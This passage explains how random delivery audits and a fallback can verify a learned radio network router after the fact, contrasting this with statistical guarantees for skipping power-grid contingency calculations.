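The guarantee limits the share of dangerous failures among those skipped, so any one of the skipped failures can still be dangerous. Stricter limits also save fewer calculations, and with a limit of 5 per cent, the smallest grid needed every calculation. Manoharan tested a change of controller with a conventional optimisation program, not a trained policy. The method stayed within its limit but saved only about 16 per cent of the calculations.

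Checking a router's decisions in the same way before they take effect would be hard. Grid operators trust their calculation of what would happen if a line failed because it is based on well-understood physics and a known network. No comparable calculation can predict whether a packet that B sends to C would reach D, because the outcome depends on hills, moving vehicles, other radios' queues and perhaps a jammer. A simulator could supply an answer, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator and would not establish that the router is safe in deployment.

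The random sample is still useful for checking deliveries afterwards. Each sender could pick some of its packets at random and ask the destination to confirm them. If a network sends 1,000 packets in ten minutes and the destinations confirm all 59 in a random sample, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 5 per cent of the 1,000 were lost. Unlike the earlier limits for test runs, this one does not require losses to be independent, because it relies only on the random choice of packets. The 59 confirmations, at 50 bytes each over three hops, would take about 3.5 seconds of transmission time in total.

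The sender should count a missing confirmation as a lost packet. Confirmations can get lost too, so the audit may understate the router's performance, especially when links are poor, but it will not overstate it. The request for confirmation should be encrypted inside the packet. Otherwise a captured relay could forward the audited packets and discard the rest.

Such an audit could trigger the fallback or a renewed approval, and it would work even if nobody had foreseen the cause of the losses. However, it covers only the ten minutes in which the senders picked the packets. If a jammer switches on in the eleventh minute, the radios have to rely on the monitor and the fallback until the next audit.
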